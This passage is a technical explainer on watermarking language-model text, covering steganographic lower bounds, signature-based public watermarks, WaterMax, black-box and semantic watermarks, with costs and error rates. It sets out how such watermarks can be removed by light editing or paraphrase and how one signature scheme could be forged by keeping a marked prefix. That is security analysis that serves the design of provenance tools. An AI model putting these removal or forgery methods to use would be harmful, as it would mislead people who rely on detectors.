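Alice could get around this if she wrote documents herself instead of drawing them. To rule that out, Dedić and colleagues choose a channel in which only M of S possible strings ever occur, and pick those M at random. Alice learns about the set only through her draws, so a string that she makes up belongs to it with probability at most M/S. If it does not belong, a warden who can test membership catches her. (The R in the theorem is S/(S − M), which is 2 if half of all strings occur.)

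An efficient warden could not store such a random set, because it has no short description. Dedić and colleagues therefore generate the set pseudorandomly from a short seed, which they give to the warden but not to Alice. They also ensure that the set has exactly M members, so that the channel actually has enough entropy and Alice's failure cannot be attributed to a lack of it.

The matching construction is a rejection sampler in which, if a document comes up a second time, Alice ignores its hash and accepts it at random with probability 2^-w. She therefore accepts every draw with the same probability, so her documents follow the channel's distribution exactly. But Bob misreads a document with probability up to about 2^(w−h), where h is the channel's min-entropy.

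This trick would also keep the redrawing scheme from looping forever. A generator that stores its draws for the current response, and flips coins when a draw repeats, finishes with probability one and makes at most 2^b draws on average, even if the prompt has only one high-entropy response. It occasionally outputs that response unmarked, but so rarely that completeness still holds.

Hopper and colleagues prove a similar lower bound with a warden who needs no secret seed. Each document in their channel is a point on a random polynomial whose degree is too high for Alice to work out the polynomial from her draws. The warden draws more points than Alice, works out the polynomial, and checks whether her document lies on it. If Alice makes at most T draws to hide w bits, the warden's advantage and Bob's error rate add up to at least about 1 − T/2^w. At w = 10 and 188 draws, this lower bound is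 about 82%, while the bound of Dedić and colleagues has just become trivial. But the bound of Hopper and colleagues covers only senders who encode one fixed-size block at a time with a fixed limit on draws.

In both proofs, the channel depends on the sender's system or its number of draws. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*, point out that each of these channels is easy for some other system designed for it. They construct a single channel that is hard for every efficient system. Its documents are random messages with valid digital signatures, so producing a new document without drawing it from the channel requires forging a signature. If secure signatures exist, no efficient system can reliably and secretly hide more than O(log λ) bits per document on this channel. This is also the limit on b in the hash scheme, and rejection sampling reaches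 it on any channel with enough entropy. The channel is artificial, but Berndt and Liśkiewicz note that signed email is similar.

### A message is not a mark

The steganographic bound does not carry over directly to watermarks, because watermarking requires only one message. In steganography, Alice has to be able to send any of 2^w messages, and the counting argument shows only that most of them take many draws. If Bob read nearly every document as "all zeros", for example, Alice could send that message with a single draw.

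Soundness closes this gap, because the corresponding detector would flag nearly every text. Soundness replaces the large number of possible messages in the argument, and it gives the full 2^b rather than 2^b/5.4.

The steganographic proof still supports one assumption in the argument from soundness, that the generator returns one of its draws unaltered. The generator could instead take a single draw and swap synonyms until the hash is all zeros, as anyone with the key could do to an essay. This would take some hashing but no further draws.

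But to do this undetectably, the generator needs the probability that the model would write each synonym. A generator that can only sample whole responses, and must stay undetectable for any model, cannot safely edit anything. On the random channel of Dedić and colleagues, an edited document would probably be one that the channel never produces. An operator who is willing to change the model's output can accept the edit and its effect on quality.

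The settings also differ in what the sender knows. Alice has only samples, whereas the operator of a language model sees the probability of every possible next token. Christ and colleagues stress this difference. The steganographic schemes they discuss either assume that the channel has enough entropy or lose security when it does not. A watermarking scheme for a chatbot cannot rely on that assumption, because some questions have only one answer.

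The redrawing scheme uses the token probabilities only to identify such predictable responses and leave them unmarked. It draws and selects responses just as Alice does, so its generation time is exponential like hers, even though the operator has much better information than she does.

### Escaping the bound

A generator that knows the token probabilities can let the key influence the sampling itself. Suppose that a model's response consists of 20 fair coin flips. Instead of flipping coins, the generator outputs the first 20 bits of a keyed pseudorandom function, and the detector flags only an exact match. Unrelated text matches with probability about 2^-20. The generator has reached b = 20 in one pass rather than a million draws, and a user who sees only this response cannot tell the difference. The lower bound does not apply, because the response now depends on the key. (A second response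 from the same bits would be identical to the first, so a practical scheme needs fresh bits every time and a detector that can find them.)

Some steganographic methods also hide bits during generation instead of sampling whole responses. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes a method that hides a number of bits per token approaching the average entropy of the tokens, the most any method could hide. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), a method by Yan and Murawaki uses close to 100% of the entropy in experiments. At that efficiency, a response with 768 bits of entropy could hide about 700 bits in a single pass, while Alice would need around 2^700 draws to hide as many by sampling whole responses.

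Watermark designers cannot simply copy such methods, because the receiver may also need the probabilities. Christ and colleagues mention an earlier steganography scheme for language models that requires this. A watermark detector has neither the probabilities nor the prompt, so it may know less than Bob, even though the operator knows more than Alice.

Without token probabilities, a generator can still avoid most of the draws by choosing among shorter pieces. The number of draws grows exponentially with the number of bits per piece, but only linearly with the number of pieces. Putting 20 bits into a whole 500-token response takes about a million draws, or 524 million tokens. If the generator splits the response into 20 pieces of 25 tokens and puts one bit into each, it needs two draws per piece on average, or 1,000 tokens in total. Each piece needs enough entropy for the watermark to stay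 undetectable. The generator must also be able to continue from a partial response.

*A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) notes that people who use another company's model through an API typically do not get the token probabilities, and describes a watermark they can apply using only sampled sequences. In steganography, *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) makes the sampled pieces as short as possible. The sender draws several candidates for a single token and selects one, using an interface that accepts a random seed and returns only tokens.

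## Embedding a signature block by block

A generator can embed hundreds of bits in a text by choosing among short blocks, but a detector with a secret key needs only about 20 bits to make false flags rare. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, online 2023, journal version January 2025) uses the extra capacity to embed a digital signature. Anyone can then run the detector, but only the operator can sign new text.

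### Why a public detector needs more bits

When detection requires a secret key, people have to send their texts to the operator. Fairoze and colleagues give two cases where this fails. A patient who wonders whether a model wrote the summary of their medical record may not want to share it. And if a company is accused in court of generating a text, the court can't rely on that company to test it. The operator could publish the key, but then anyone could watermark any text.

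A public detector also needs a large b. At b = 20, someone with a copy of the detector could test a million rewordings of an essay in seconds and expect to find about one that it flags. The false-positive rate must therefore be too low for any search to succeed, even by an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works.

Digital signatures provide this. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

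- Gen outputs a secret signing key and a matching public key.
- Sign takes the secret key and a message, and outputs a signature of s bits.
- Verify takes the public key, a message and a signature, and outputs true or false.

The scheme is unforgeable if an efficient attacker who has the public key and can request signatures on any messages has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. Operators can sign a hash of the message instead of the message itself, so s doesn't depend on the message's length. Fairoze and colleagues use 328-bit BLS (Boneh-Lynn-Shacham) signatures in their experiments.

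A signature is usually stored as separate data attached to a document, so it is lost when someone copies only the text. A watermark has to embed the signature in the words.

### From signature to text

The generator takes these steps:

1. Draw a block of ℓ tokens from the model as usual. This block is the message.
2. Hash the message and sign the hash with the secret key.
3. Add some redundancy to the signature with an error-correcting code, and mask the result by combining it with a second hash of the message.
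4. Draw the next block of ℓ tokens and hash it. If the hash equals the next β bits of the masked signature, keep the block. Otherwise discard it and draw again from the same point.
5. Repeat step 4 until the text contains the whole signature.

If the response is long enough, the generator starts again at step 1 and embeds another signature.

The detector takes ℓ tokens as the message, hashes the blocks that follow to read the embedded bits, removes the mask, corrects errors and runs Verify. The message's starting position is unknown, so the detector tries every one. It needs the public key and the text, but not the prompt or the model.

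The mask keeps the embedding from changing the distribution of the model's output. Take β = 1 and suppose the hash divides the possible next blocks into two groups of equal total probability. Drawing a block normally is then the same as tossing a fair coin for the hash bit and drawing a block from the matching group. The generator replaces the coin with a bit of the masked signature. As long as these bits look random, so does the choice of group, and every block keeps its usual probability. Without the mask, the redundancy from the error-correcting code would give the bits a visible pattern.

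The hash functions also take a random string, which is part of the public key. Anyone who has that string can run the detector, so undetectability (which the paper calls distortion-freeness) holds only for observers who lack the public key and therefore can't compute the hashes. It still protects quality, because readers don't compute hashes when they judge a text.

### What each block costs

A block has the right hash with probability 2^-β, so the generator draws each block 2^β times on average. The signature fills s/β blocks of ℓ tokens, and embedding it takes an average of

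2^β × ℓ × s/β

generated tokens. The finished text contains ℓ × s/β of them, plus the message block. The overhead factor is therefore 2^β, whatever the length of the signature. If s doubles, the text has to be twice as long, but each delivered token takes as much computation as before. Redrawing whole responses until they matched 328 bits would take 2^328 draws.

For a signature of 328 bits and blocks of four tokens, the formula gives:

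| β | Block draws per embedded bit (2^β/β) | Tokens in the text | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,312 | 2,624 |
| 2 | 2 | 656 | 2,624 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 437 | 3,500 |
| 4 | 4 | 328 | 5,248 |
| 8 | 32 | 164 | 41,984 |

Going from β = 1 to β = 2 halves the text needed to embed a signature without changing the total computation, which helps only if the operator wants short text. In a response that would have had 2,000 tokens anyway, the generator discards 1,312 tokens to embed one signature at β = 1 and 1,968 at β = 2. Beyond β = 2, shortening the text increases both the total computation and the number of discarded tokens. A larger β also requires more plausible continuations for each block, since four tokens can hit any of 256 hash values only if the model has many more than 256 plausible ways to continue.

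The main drawback is therefore that the text must be long enough to hold a complete signature. At β = 1, a 500-token answer holds only 125 bits of a 328-bit signature, and the detector cannot use a partial signature. In a statistical watermark, by contrast, every token adds a little evidence. An operator who uses signatures has to accept that most short answers will be unmarked.

Embedding block by block lets the service display each block as soon as it passes, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole response. It also lets the generator draw several candidates for a block in parallel. Fairoze and colleagues point out that an outside company could add the watermark to a model through an API, because the method doesn't need exact token probabilities. They expect this to be too expensive for many uses, since the number of requests would grow in proportion to the length of the text.

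### Blocks with too little entropy

The proof assumes that every block has a min-entropy of at least α bits (no block is likelier than 2^-α), whatever the prompt and the preceding text. Under this assumption, a random hash function almost always divides the possible blocks nearly evenly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share with hash bit 1 differs from one half by

½ × √α × 2^(-α/2)

or more with probability at most 2 × e^(-α/2). (The paper prints 2 × 2^-α, which is slightly too optimistic but does not affect the conclusion.)

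At α = 44, the difference stays below one in a million. If tokens carry 1.5 bits each, reaching α = 44 takes blocks of about 30 tokens, and a 328-bit signature at β = 1 needs nearly 10,000 tokens. With blocks of three or four tokens, α is at best around 4 to 6 bits. At α = 4, the formula only limits the share to between 25% and 75%, which is a very weak guarantee. Stronger undetectability therefore also requires longer text.

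Some blocks have hardly any entropy. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex". If "Rex" has the wrong hash, the generator could redraw it forever. Fairoze and colleagues therefore limit the number of draws. When the generator reaches the limit, it keeps the block whose hash comes closest to the target, and the detector later corrects the wrong bits. The error-correcting code can repair only γ such blocks per signature. After that many, the algorithm as printed no longer limits draws, so the generator could redraw the next predictable block forever.

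Error correction recovers the signature but doesn't preserve the model's distribution. Suppose a block has two possible continuations, with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and their hash bits differ. The target bit matches the rare continuation half the time, and a generator limited to 100 draws then finds that continuation 63% of the time. The rare continuation therefore appears in about 32% of responses instead of 1%, and if it is a factual mistake, users will notice.

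The whole-response scheme avoids this problem by measuring the entropy of a response before it selects anything. A block scheme could extend each block until it had collected enough entropy, but the detector doesn't have the model's probabilities, so it would have to try different endpoints for every block. Fairoze and colleagues consider this for the message block, where it only slows detection. For the hundreds of blocks that carry the signature, the number of combinations of endpoints would grow exponentially with the number of blocks.

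### The guarantees in numbers

Theorem 3.1 of the paper describes the scheme by four quantities. For β = 1, with s now counting the embedded bits after error correction, they are:

- Completeness: the detector flags marked text of at least ℓ + ℓs tokens, except with negligible probability.
- Robustness: it still flags the text after editing if a stretch of 2(ℓ + ℓs) tokens survives intact. A stretch this long contains a full message and signature wherever it begins.
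- Unforgeability: a flagged text must share at least ℓ consecutive tokens with some text that the operator marked.
- Distortion: an observer without the public key gains an advantage that shrinks exponentially in α.

With ℓ = 4 and s = 328, a mark takes 1,316 tokens, and an intact stretch of 2,632 tokens guarantees that a mark survives.

Changing one word in every thousand is enough to remove the watermark. The error-correcting code hardly helps, because each block's hash also covers all earlier blocks of the same signature, so an edit to one block scrambles the bits of every later block in that signature.

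### What the experiments measured

Fairoze and colleagues tested the scheme on news prompts. They measured blocks in characters instead of tokens because software may split the same text into different tokens when reading it back. Blocks had 16 or 32 characters, and the embedded string had 328 bits, or 360 with enough redundancy to tolerate two faulty blocks. A signature took about 1,000 tokens with 16-character blocks and about 2,000 with 32-character blocks. The paper reports the 1,000-token figure for both β = 1 and β = 2, although by its formula β = 2 should need half as much text.

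The paper plots generation times without listing them, so only comparisons are available. On Mistral 7B, generation without a watermark was fastest. The signature scheme took about half as long as the same team's implementation of the token-by-token watermark of Christ and colleagues, though neither implementation was optimised. The token-by-token implementation spent most of its time converting the model's vocabulary into bits.

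For the smaller model OPT-2.7B, the formula predicts equal generation times for 16-character blocks at β = 1 and β = 2, and twice that time for 32-character blocks at β = 2. According to the caption of the paper's chart, the measurements agree, although one sentence in the main text reverses the order. Allowing two faulty blocks noticeably reduced both the average time and its variation on prompts where the generator had been getting stuck.

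Detection took about 0.01 seconds, while the other watermark took between 10 and 10,000 seconds. But the detector was given the position where the signature began. Without it, the detector would have to check every starting position, and its running time would grow with the length of the text.

To test quality, the team asked GPT-4 Turbo to score 250 completions per setting from 0 to 100. Average scores lay between 27 and 40 for all methods, including plain generation, with no statistically significant differences. This suggests that none of the methods severely damages quality, but the scores varied so widely that the test could have missed a moderate loss. The comparison also leaves out the effect of the minimum length, because the generator could not end its text until the signature was complete and the other methods had to match its token count. A chatbot with this minimum length would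 answer a simple question with a thousand tokens.

### False flags and forgeries

A false flag is practically impossible for a text chosen without knowledge of the keys. The mask turns whatever the detector reads into 328 random bits, and a message has only one valid BLS signature. Without error correction, the probability of a match is 2^-328 at each starting position, or about 2^-318 for a text with 1,000 starting positions. Checking that many positions makes a false match about 2^10 times as likely, which would ruin a detector with b = 10 but makes no practical difference here.

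This bound gives little assurance against an attacker, who has the public key and doesn't have to rely on luck. Against attackers, the false-positive rate depends on how hard it is to forge a signature. If someone found a fast way to forge BLS signatures, they could make the detector flag any text that is long enough and leaves enough room for rewording, although the bound for fixed texts would still hold.

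Unforgeability for watermarks extends soundness to texts that depend on the keys. The attacker receives the public key and as many marked responses as they like, and wins by producing a flagged text that shares no ℓ consecutive tokens with any of those responses. Any flagged text contains a message block with a valid signature. The attacker's text has no block in common with the marked responses, so the operator never signed that message (unless two blocks have the same hash, which is very unlikely), and the attacker has forged a signature.

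A forgery can easily share ℓ tokens with a genuine response, so the theorem of Fairoze and colleagues does not support their claim that a forgery must consist overwhelmingly of genuine tokens. An attacker can take a marked response, keep its first 16 characters, and read off the masked signature that follows. They can then run step 4 of the generator with their own model and prompt until the new text contains the same bits. The result starts with 16 genuine characters, continues with some 5,000 characters of whatever the attacker wanted, and passes verification. At β = 1 this takes two draws per block, the same as for the operator.

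The paper discusses a version of this attack in which the attacker replaces individual blocks, and it makes each hash depend on the earlier blocks to prevent that. This doesn't stop an attacker who rewrites the blocks in order. The operator can instead sign a longer passage, say 1,000 tokens, without lengthening the signature. An attacker would then have to copy the whole passage, but could still rewrite the text that carries its signature.

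### Signatures that survive editing

Signing a longer passage makes the watermark more fragile, since changing a single letter invalidates the signature. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) addresses both problems with signatures that stay valid for all texts close to the signed one and no others.

A broader reason they want unforgeability is that soundness doesn't protect someone who reads a chatbot's answer and writes their own version, because that text is no longer independent of the key. As marked text spreads, even people who never use the model may pick up its phrasing. Under their definition of unforgeability, an efficient attacker who sees marked responses cannot produce a flagged text that is far from all of them. This also protects honest users who rewrite an answer thoroughly.

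Lin and colleagues write the text in binary and call two texts close if they differ in at most a fixed fraction of their bits. Their main tool is a property-preserving hash, which gives each text a short digest so that comparing two digests shows whether the texts are close. Even someone who knows the hash function can't find two texts for which this comparison gives the wrong answer. The operator computes the digest of a passage and signs it with an ordinary signature. A verifier checks the signature and then compares the signed digest with the digest of the text being checked.

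The watermarking scheme divides the response into long blocks and embeds the signature of each block in the next one. In a flagged sequence, every block except the last must then be close to the corresponding block in a consecutive run from a single marked response. The last block is exempt because no later block carries its signature. Someone who wants to attach the watermark to harmful text can therefore change the last block, but has to leave the earlier ones nearly as they were.

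The digest can also reveal the original wording. Given a digest and a slightly edited text, a verifier flips bits of the text until it barely counts as close to the original. Flipping one more bit then keeps the text close only if that bit already differed from the original, so the verifier can find every difference by testing the bits one at a time. A teacher could use this to see which passage a student started from and how much the student changed.

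Tolerating more edits again requires longer text, because the digest needs more bits, even though an ordinary signature has a fixed length. Suppose a block has 4,096 tokens, each written as 16 bits, and the embedding method of Fairoze and colleagues puts one bit into every four tokens. The block can then hold 1,024 bits. An ordinary signature takes 328 of them and a standard hash 256, which leaves 440 for tolerating edits. Each flipped bit that the signature should tolerate takes about 16 bits, so the limit is around 27 flipped bits. Replacing a token flips about eight bits, so the signature survives only about three replaced tokens in 4,096.

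Another method, based on pseudorandom codes, embeds enough bits to tolerate a constant fraction of errors, but its detector needs a secret key. With either method, the guarantee covers only substitutions. If someone inserts a word near the beginning, all later bits shift and the texts no longer count as close. Lin and colleagues prove their results but do not test an implementation, so it is unclear how well the scheme would work on real text.

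### Keeping the signature out of the text

The text could be much shorter if it didn't have to contain the signature. *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) signs a 32-bit identifier and publishes the signed record in a registry, so the text only has to provide statistical evidence for the identifier.

The scheme expands the identifier into 96 check bits, each of which combines three of the identifier's bits. Every candidate token gets a label, which depends on the four tokens before it and assigns the token to one check bit with a vote of 0 or 1. The generator favors tokens whose votes match their check bits. The detector takes a majority vote for each check bit and accepts a registry record if a large enough share θ of the record's check bits match the majorities. An edit removes or corrupts only a few votes.

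Fu and colleagues tested 30 texts of 2,000 tokens from LLaMA-3 8B. The detector accepted all of the unedited texts and at least 29 of the 30 after each of eight kinds of editing, such as replacing a tenth of the tokens. The generator tried an average of 3.24 candidates per token, and at 27% of positions it stopped trying candidates and sampled normally. Trying candidates takes much less computation than redrawing blocks, because all candidates for a token come from a single run of the model. Fu and colleagues did not measure text quality.

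Its false-positive guarantee is far weaker than that of a signature in the text. With R records in the registry and n check bits, and leaving aside the chance of forging a record or predicting the labels, the bound for unbiased votes is

R × exp(−2n(θ − ½)²).

At the default θ = 0.5, the exponent is zero, so the bound is useless. At θ = 0.7 with all 96 check bits, the bound is about 2^-11 for a single record but 46% for a registry of 1,000 records. Longer text can't improve this, since n never exceeds 96.

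The detector accepted none of 90 negative examples, a third of which were marked texts tested in the wrong context. A sample of this size can't rule out a false-positive rate of 3%. The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description. Unmarked text should agree with about half of the check bits by chance, so the detector should have accepted roughly half of the unmarked texts at θ = 0.5 and nearly all of them at θ = 0.3. It accepted none at either setting, so the prototype must apply some stricter test.

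A more basic difficulty is keeping the labels secret. The operator is supposed to compute them with a secret key, using a method based on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, and anyone should be able to check them with a public key. Fu and colleagues state that they have not yet built such a function and that their prototype uses a placeholder. Even with a working function, the interface they describe would expose the labels, because each token has only 96 × 2 = 192 possible labels and anyone who can check a label can try them all. With the labels and a published record, an attacker can generate new text whose tokens count as votes for the operator's identifier. The signature then proves that the operator registered the identifier, but not that the operator's model wrote any of the text.

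## Choosing among several drafts

The redrawing loop and the signature scheme both discard any draft whose hash does not match exactly. A generator can instead make a small, fixed number of drafts and keep the one with the strongest watermark. Each choice adds a little statistical evidence, which can add up to a lot over a long text. These designs are not meant to provide a cryptographic guarantee, and the most efficient needs only about 1.5 draws per response.

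### The best of n drafts

*WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) builds its scheme around a detector that computes p-values. The detector gives every token a pseudorandom score that depends on the key, the token and the five tokens before it. In unmarked text, these scores behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector adds them up and converts the total into a p-value. It counts each six-token sequence only once, since a repeated phrase would otherwise add the same scores again.

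The generator leaves the model's probabilities alone. It writes n drafts for the same prompt and returns the one with the lowest p-value.

The p-value of an unmarked draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so all n drafts lie above some value x with probability (1 − x)^n. Integrating this over x gives the average of the smallest p-value:

∫ (1 − x)^n dx = 1/(n + 1), with x running from 0 to 1.

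The smallest p-value among n drafts averages 1/(n + 1), which is 1/16 for 15 drafts. This corresponds to log2(n + 1) bits, so keeping the best draft gains roughly log2(n) bits.

The odds formula allows a more exact count. A p-value of p is n(1 − p)^(n−1) times as likely for the best of n drafts as for an unmarked text. This factor never exceeds n, so a single choice can never provide more than log2(n) bits of evidence. On average it provides

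log2(n) − 1.44 × (n − 1)/n bits.

| Drafts (n) | Average smallest p-value | Average evidence per choice (bits) | Choices for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.28 | 72 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1.17 | 18 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 2.02 | 10 |
| 15 | 1/16 | 2.56 | 8 |
| 32 | 1/33 | 3.60 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 1/1,025 | 8.56 | 3 |

If the generator chooses only once, among complete responses, the scheme takes as much generation time as the redrawing loop. The detector flags the best of n drafts at threshold 2^-b with probability 1 − (1 − 2^-b)^n, which is also the detection rate of the loop with a limit of n draws. At b = 10 and n = 15, it would flag 1.5% of responses. Giboulot and Furon calculate that flagging 96% at a false-positive rate of one in a million (b ≈ 20) would take over three million drafts per response. The lower bound for whole-response sampling implies that no such scheme can do much better.

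### Adding up passages

Giboulot and Furon therefore divide the text into passages. The generator writes n drafts of the first passage, keeps the best, writes n continuations of it, and so on. With 15 drafts of each passage, a 512-token text in nine passages requires 135 short drafts, which contain as many tokens as 15 complete texts. For this setup, they calculate a detection rate of 96% at one false flag in a million. This rate agrees with the table, since nine choices at 2.56 bits each provide 23 bits on average.

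The generator writes n times as many tokens as it delivers, regardless of the number of passages. Dividing the text into shorter passages therefore provides more evidence for the same computation, as long as the drafts of each passage still differ.

Redrawing until a hash matches would yield more evidence per draw than keeping the best of n drafts. Matching two hash bits takes four draws on average and provides two bits of evidence, while the best of four drafts provides only 0.9. For large n, keeping the best draft takes about 2.7 times as many draws for the same evidence. But with this method the generator always finishes after n drafts of each passage, can write them in parallel, and cannot get stuck on a predictable phrase.

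In their main experiments, Giboulot and Furon used texts of up to 256 tokens, with 16 passages and ten drafts of each. The best of ten drafts scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. Over 16 passages, the total comes to √16 × 1.54 ≈ 6.2 standard deviations, while a false-positive rate of one in a million requires 4.75. Their formula then predicts a detection rate of about 99%. On 296 news articles, book summaries and stories from Llama-3-8B, they measured a rate close to 100% at every temperature they tried. (Temperature controls how much randomness the software allows in its choice of tokens.)

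Because the detector adds up token scores, it does not need the passages' starting positions, and edits weaken the evidence gradually. If an edit randomises a fifth of the scores, the formula predicts that detection falls to about 59%. Replacing one token in thirty can do this, since each replacement changes up to six scores. Neither this scheme nor the two token-level watermarks in the comparison remained detectable after the text was translated into another language and back.

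Giboulot and Furon checked the false-positive rate by running the detector on 100,000 Wikipedia articles with each of ten keys, and found that the rates matched the theory. But at their main setting, a million tests should produce only about one false positive, so the experiment mostly supports the theory at less strict thresholds.

The scheme took about 30 minutes to generate the 296 texts on one graphics processor, compared with six minutes for either token-level watermark. It generates ten times as many tokens but takes only five times as long, because the processor handles the drafts of a passage in parallel. The processor has to generate the passages one after another, so adding passages slows generation more than adding drafts does.

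### When the same draft comes up twice

Choosing the draft with the best score changes the model's output distribution if some drafts are identical. Suppose a passage has two possible continuations, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the generator draws ten drafts. All ten are the common continuation 35% of the time. Otherwise both continuations appear. Identical drafts get the same score, so extra copies don't improve a continuation's chances, and each continuation wins half the time, averaged over keys. The rare continuation therefore appears in about 33% of responses instead of 10%.

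Giboulot and Furon show that this distortion disappears when every possible passage is very unlikely, as is usually the case with passages of 16 tokens. It never occurs with exactly two drafts. They also make the drafts of a passage more varied by searching for n different, likely openings instead of sampling them. They found practically no loss of quality with openings of six tokens.

*A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* corrects the distortion by counting the copies of each draft. The scheme uses the key and the draft's tokens to compute a number u between 0 and 1 for each distinct draft. It scores a draft that the model wrote c times as u^(1/c), then returns the draft with the highest score. (The paper's formula has the exponent n/c, which gives the same ranking.) Since u^(1/c) has the same distribution as the largest of c independent draws of u, a draft that makes up nine of ten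 samples has a 90% chance of being returned.

Each response then has its original probability, provided that different token sequences get independent scores. This property, called distortion-freeness, is weaker than undetectability because it concerns one response at a time, averaged over keys, while an operator reuses one key for many responses. In an extreme test with 1,024 candidates for each token, the fixed key clearly changed the output. The text was more predictable, with a perplexity of 2.61 compared with 3.50 for ordinary sampling. As the number of candidates grows, such a generator also comes closer to giving the same answer every time to the same prompt.

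The experiments used Mistral-7B, 5,233 prompts, and texts cut to between 25 and 250 tokens. The paper mainly reports the AUC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one. With blocks of 50 tokens, the AUC rose from 70% with two candidates per block to 94% with 32. Choosing each token separately from 32 candidates raised it to 98%. More candidates did not help much, partly because many were duplicates. After Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrased the text, detection was close to guessing.

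For the best of n distinct drafts, the AUC should be 1 − 1/(n + 1), because an unmarked text beats the chosen draft with probability 1/(n + 1), which is also the draft's average p-value. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* uses the same correction for images, but gives images with similar content the same score. With 32 candidates, the AUC for a single image was 92% instead of the ideal 97%, probably because some candidates shared a score. Averaging the scores of ten images raised the AUC to 100% after rounding.

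A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most images at a strict threshold. At b = 10, a detector can catch at most about 3% of single images that a generator chose from 32 candidates, even though the AUC for these images is 92%.

### Redrawing sentences until their meaning fits

A paraphrase replaces the tokens these detectors score but usually preserves the meaning. Semantic watermarks are therefore based on a sentence's meaning. Software converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The generator redraws a sentence until its embedding falls into a region the watermark allows.

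*Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several such schemes. SemStamp (2024) divides the embedding space into eight regions and pseudorandomly allows two of them for each sentence. SimMark (2025) requires the similarity between the embeddings of consecutive sentences to lie in a fixed interval, such as 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

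If a share g of the sentences the model would naturally write falls in the allowed region, each candidate passes with probability g, and the generator needs 1/g candidates on average. Sun and colleagues measured 99 candidates per sentence for SemStamp, although it allows a quarter of the regions, which suggests four.

Some regions contain more of the likely sentences than others. After a sentence about interest rates, most continuations also concern interest rates, and many fall into the same one or two regions. If the watermark allows those regions, nearly every candidate passes. If it does not, the generator may have to redraw dozens of times. Choosing regions at random makes g correct on average, but the slow cases account for most of the generation time. For example, if half of all contexts accept 50% of sentences and the other half accept 2%, the generator needs an average of (2 + 50)/2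 = 26 candidates, not the four or so implied by the average acceptance rate of 26%.

HammingMark, proposed by Sun and colleagues, centres the allowed region on the previous sentence. Eight random planes divide the embedding space, and a sentence's eight-bit code records which side of each plane its embedding lies on. The positions of the planes are the secret key. The generator accepts a sentence if at least six of its eight bits match the code of the sentence before it. Only 37 of the 256 possible codes pass, but a sentence on the same subject is likely to have one of them.

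Sun and colleagues measured how many natural sentences each rule accepts by drawing 300 continuations for each of 100 prompts. As a control, they tested a rule that allows 37 codes chosen at random.

| Rule | Natural sentences accepted | Candidates per accepted sentence | Tokens per accepted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 4% | 99.3 | 1,694 |
| 37 random codes | 15% | 14.7 | 273 |
| SimMark | 34% | 8.1 | 187 |
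| HammingMark | 58% | 2.2 | 41.58 |

HammingMark needs about 73% fewer candidates and 78% fewer tokens than SimMark. The comparison with random codes shows that the saving comes from placing the region near the previous sentence, because both rules allow the same number of codes. In every row, the number of candidates needed is higher than one divided by the average acceptance share, as expected if some contexts accept very few sentences.

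Part of HammingMark's advantage comes from its limit of 16 candidates. If none passes, the generator keeps the last one, which happened for 0.6% to 2.7% of sentences. SemStamp averages 99 candidates, which requires a much higher limit.

### What a cheap sentence test can prove

A rule that accepts most natural sentences also accepts most unmarked ones, so each accepted sentence provides little evidence. On average, it provides at most about log2(2.2) ≈ 1.1 bits for distinguishing marked output from the same model's unmarked output. The test texts had about 200 tokens, or around ten sentences, so they provide at most about 11 bits in total. This is enough for the 1% false-positive rate that Sun and colleagues used, but too little for reliable detection at b = 20.

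At that rate, HammingMark's detector caught at least 97% of unedited texts in the tests on web text and books. It compares all eight bits of neighbouring sentences and adds up the matches, so a sentence that no longer passes can still add to the total. For web text from Mistral-7B, it caught 94% of texts after DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrote them, compared with 32% for SemStamp and 25% for SimMark.

Requiring more matching bits gives the operator stronger evidence but takes more computation. Requiring five reduced the average to 1.3 candidates per sentence, but detection of unedited web text fell from 98% to 71%. Requiring seven took an average of 6.4 candidates and made the watermark more robust to paraphrasing, although it moved the text's perplexity further from that of ordinary output.

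HammingMark does not satisfy weak soundness, because natural text can pass the test under every key. As an extreme example, if a text repeats the same sentence ten times, neighbouring sentences match in all eight bits wherever the planes lie, so the detector always flags it. Song lyrics with a refrain, or a contract full of nearly identical clauses, could cause similar problems.

Sun and colleagues cannot calculate the false-positive rate from the key alone, so they set the detection threshold using 500 unmarked texts for each kind of writing. At a 1% rate, only about five of each 500 exceed the threshold, and the rate could differ for other kinds of writing. When they tested marked texts with the wrong key, the detector flagged 8%, eight times the target rate for unmarked text. This suggests that the watermark makes neighbouring sentences more similar in a way that any key can partly detect.

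Rejection also changes the distribution of the output. In the redrawing loop, each new response gets an independent hash, so every draft has the same chance of passing. Under a semantic rule, however, sentences with similar meanings tend to pass or fail together, so the rule can exclude a whole line of thought. If it accepts 58% of natural sentences in some context, the other 42% disappear and the accepted ones become 1/0.58 ≈ 1.7 times as likely. Averaging over keys does not remove this bias in HammingMark, because under every key a sentence that resembles the previous one is more likely to pass than an abrupt change of subject.

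Sun and colleagues drew 300 continuations of the same context with each watermark and compared their meanings using a separate embedding model. HammingMark preserved 95% of the average distance between continuations, SimMark 79%, and SemStamp 50%. HammingMark's perplexity on web text was 4.61, close to the 4.51 of unmarked text. A reader of a single response would probably not notice the watermark, but someone who draws many responses to the same prompt could find that some kinds of response are missing.

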